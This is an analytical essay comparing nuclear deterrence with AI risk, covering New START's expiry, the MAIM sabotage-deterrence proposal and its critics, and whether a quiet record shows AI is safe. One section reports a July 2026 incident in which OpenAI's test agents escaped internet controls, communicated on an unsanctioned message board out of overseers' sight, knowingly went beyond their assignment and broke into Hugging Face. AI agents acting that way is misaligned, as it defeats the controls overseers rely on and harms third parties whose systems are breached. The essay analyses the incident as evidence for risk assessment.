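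New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year. President Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, he said in January 2026 that if the treaty expired, it expired, and a better agreement would follow.

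Analysts quoted in SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* expect that the United States and Russia could each add hundreds of warheads to their existing missiles within a few years. The two countries also no longer exchange information under the treaty, and NTI warns that this encourages each to plan for the worst.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that their governments had made the same statement in 2022, and had been holding a formal dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. No negotiations on new limits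 have begun.

China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025. That is about a seventh of Russia's usable stockpile, but China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. It used to store nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it may now have up to 34 deployed.

This build-up could raise the possible death toll while making war less likely. China's new deployments seem intended to strengthen its ability to retaliate, and the United States would be less tempted to strike first if it could not disarm China. But with more warheads, a war between the two countries could kill more people, and keeping some of the warheads ready to fire creates new opportunities for accidents. It is hard to say whether the build-up makes war more or less likely overall.

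The number of pairs of possible nuclear opponents has also grown, from 10 among the five nuclear-armed states at the end of 1964 to 36 among today's nine. Most of these pairs have little to fight about. The most dangerous are probably the United States with Russia, China or North Korea, and India with Pakistan or China. The invented figures below show how more rivalries can make nuclear war more likely even as expected deaths fall.

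| | One large rivalry | Five smaller rivalries |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of nuclear war in each | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Annual chance of any nuclear war | 0.2% | About 0.5% |
| Deaths if war comes | 1 billion | 500 million in one, 100 million in each of the others |
| Expected deaths per year | 2 million | 900,000 |

With five rivalries, nuclear war is two and a half times as likely, but expected deaths are less than half as high. If a second rivalry became as deadly as the largest, expected deaths would rise to 1.3 million a year, even though the chance of war would stay the same.

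When New START expired, the United Nations warned that the risk of nuclear use was the highest in decades (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). This is a judgement rather than a measurement. It is plausible compared with the 1990s, but nobody can show that the risk is higher than in 1962 or 1983. The possible toll of a nuclear war is probably well below its peak, though the number of usable warheads has begun to rise again. Complacency may be one reason the treaty lapsed, but the war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China explain more of the recent change.

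### Deterrence between AI powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known comparison between AI and nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They compare AI with deterrence itself, not with a danger that grows during a calm.

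Hendrycks and colleagues describe an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. In their account, a state that built superintelligence first might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would suffer either way, so they would try to stop the project before it was finished. They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try to build superintelligence.

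The main difference is that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on sabotage before a project succeeds. A government therefore has to know how far its rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments often won't know this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a cheap and capable model in January 2025. The work is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to react. The United States might miss a Chinese project to build superintelligence, or it might see China stockpiling chips for ordinary cloud computing, mistake this for such a project and attack.

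*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, tests the scheme against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It finds that the most serious problem is with the red lines, the limits a state must not cross. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as one such limit, but laboratories automate their work gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. Inspections would help, but a state might have to threaten sabotage to get them, and it is hard to make that threat before seeing what a rival is doing.

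MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. A developer whose model is damaged can restore a saved copy. If delay does not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, its rivals would have to threaten wider attacks, which would again risk a great-power war. MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where violations are easier to see and stop.

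In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford adds that it may be hard to tell who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that the right measures could turn the urge to sabotage into a stable arrangement. Their first claim is plausible, but it supports only the conclusion that attacks are likely, and deterrence also requires them to be effective.

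*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth making only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of striking. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, the prize must be worth 122 if the strike would succeed nine times in ten, and 9,100 if it would succeed once in ten. A secure second-strike capability therefore makes waiting the better choice for nearly any prize. The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most tasks, has no equivalent. A winner who controlled the technology would dominate the loser completely, and if the winner lost control of it, the loser would be ruined as well.

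This depends on the winner being able to neutralise the loser's existing weapons. If the loser could still retaliate with missile submarines, the prize for winning the race would be smaller.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's victory seemed close, but expects it to slow AI only temporarily. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

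Some researchers think states might hold back from an AI race even without a threat of sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The reasoning resembles that of the limited-attack game. Suppose a state that races alone gains W if it keeps control of its AI and loses L if it doesn't. It does better to pause when the chance of losing control is above W/(W + L), which is 10 percent if L is nine times W. If both states believed the chance was that high, each would prefer to pause as long as the other did. But either might still race if it thought the other was racing, so a moratorium would also require each to see what the other was doing.

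### How far the comparison holds

The nuclear argument is that deterrence reduces great-power wars but makes a larger catastrophe possible. AI fits the first part only loosely. It may well prevent ordinary harm by improving medicine or finding flaws in software, but it also helps criminals, and there is still no reliable measure of the net effect. The benefits also come about differently. Nuclear weapons deter because of the catastrophe they could cause, so making them harmless would end the benefit, whereas a program that reads medical scans would work just as well if no AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of AI's benefits could therefore survive strict limits on the most dangerous systems, although others may need the same general abilities that create the risk.

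Rendall's idea of a front-loaded good may fit AI better. A company that releases a powerful model earns money from it right away, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, perhaps years later.

AI has no close equivalent to nuclear retaliation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, could at most restrain governments. It could not prevent an accident, because a threat to bomb a data centre would not make a company's engineers notice a flaw they had missed. Fear of retaliation doesn't prevent nuclear accidents either.

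The largest possible harm from AI is also much less certain. Scientists disagree about soot and famine, but they have measured nuclear explosions, and analysts can estimate how many warheads exist. AI has no comparable unit, and informed people disagree about whether the worst case is a costly failure of computer networks or the end of humanity. A break-even calculation like the one for nuclear war would need an estimate of deaths, which for AI would be close to a guess.

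AI differs from nuclear weapons most in how fast it changes, and this is also where it most clearly fits the pattern of a danger that could grow during a calm. A missile on alert today works much as it did in 1980, so the decades since then are at least relevant evidence. AI systems improve within months. If only the last six months of experience applied to the newest models, the rule of three would rule out only rates above six catastrophes a year, a limit too high to be useful. Experience with older models is some evidence about newer ones, so we know more than this, but a quiet record with weaker systems doesn't show what stronger ones will do.

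### The warning of July 2026

Small incidents can show a growing danger before a large incident happens. In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". It states that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

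Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records, and some activity was missing from their data, so these numbers are approximate.

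There were warning signs before the incident. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, and late that month one of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, closed some of the security gaps and resumed testing, but the people in charge of the repair did not understand why the agents' messages mattered. The agents soon found another way to communicate. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what they had done, more than a week after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

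As with the shuttle's seals, people fixed the immediate problem and carried on without learning what it meant. Luck may have helped limit the damage. METR reports that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before the alert, and does not know why so many stopped at once. The agents also passed their discoveries to each other, so one agent's way around a barrier became available to hundreds, and their failures were not independent.

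In some respects, though, this warning worked better than the nuclear ones. The incident on the Soviet submarine off Cuba took about forty years to become public, while Hugging Face disclosed the break-in within days and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. OpenAI then isolated the model most responsible, delayed some training and spent more on monitoring. But the public learned this much partly because the agents had attacked another company, and an incident that stayed inside one laboratory could have remained secret.

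People also disagreed about how much the warning meant. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington that week to press for a quick release of the company's latest model. An article in Lawfare accepts that the incident was real but argues that OpenAI used it to advertise how powerful its models were. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* finds little new in the hack and asks why this one caught people's attention.

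The incident is good evidence that AI agents can escape controls and cooperate in ways their developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards, and nobody was hurt. Researchers can use two centuries of wars to estimate how often small ones grow into large ones, but for AI they have only a few small incidents and no catastrophe.

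### When a quiet record does show safety

Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk can reply that a record without disasters is also what we would expect if AI were safe. Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman have made this argument about nuclear weapons, and Rendall answers that nobody should expect a rare disaster within 75 years. Rendall's answer leaves open the possibility of danger but doesn't show that the danger exists. People who fear AI can't count both incidents and the lack of them as proof of danger.

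A long calm should lower everyone's estimate of the danger, as the sceptics say, but how far depends on the number of real tests. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a year with few crashes is strong evidence that flying is safe. AI systems answer far more questions than that, which is strong evidence that an ordinary use will not cause a disaster. But the feared catastrophe would probably come from a few unusually capable systems under unusual conditions, and there have been few tests of those.

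ChatGPT came out four years ago. If the risk of an AI catastrophe had been 10 percent a year since then, there would still have been a 66 percent chance of avoiding one, compared with 100 percent if there had been no risk. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the sceptics' view that there is no risk as under that high estimate, and barely more likely than under an estimate of 1 percent a year.

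Sceptics would have a stronger case if they could show that safeguards work, and not only that no disaster has happened. If AI is becoming safer, developers should be stopping more escapes at the first barrier as models improve, and finding the rest within hours. If the danger is growing, more incidents should be getting as far as the one in July did before anyone notices. Outsiders could tell which is happening only if companies reported the escapes they stopped as well as the ones that became public.
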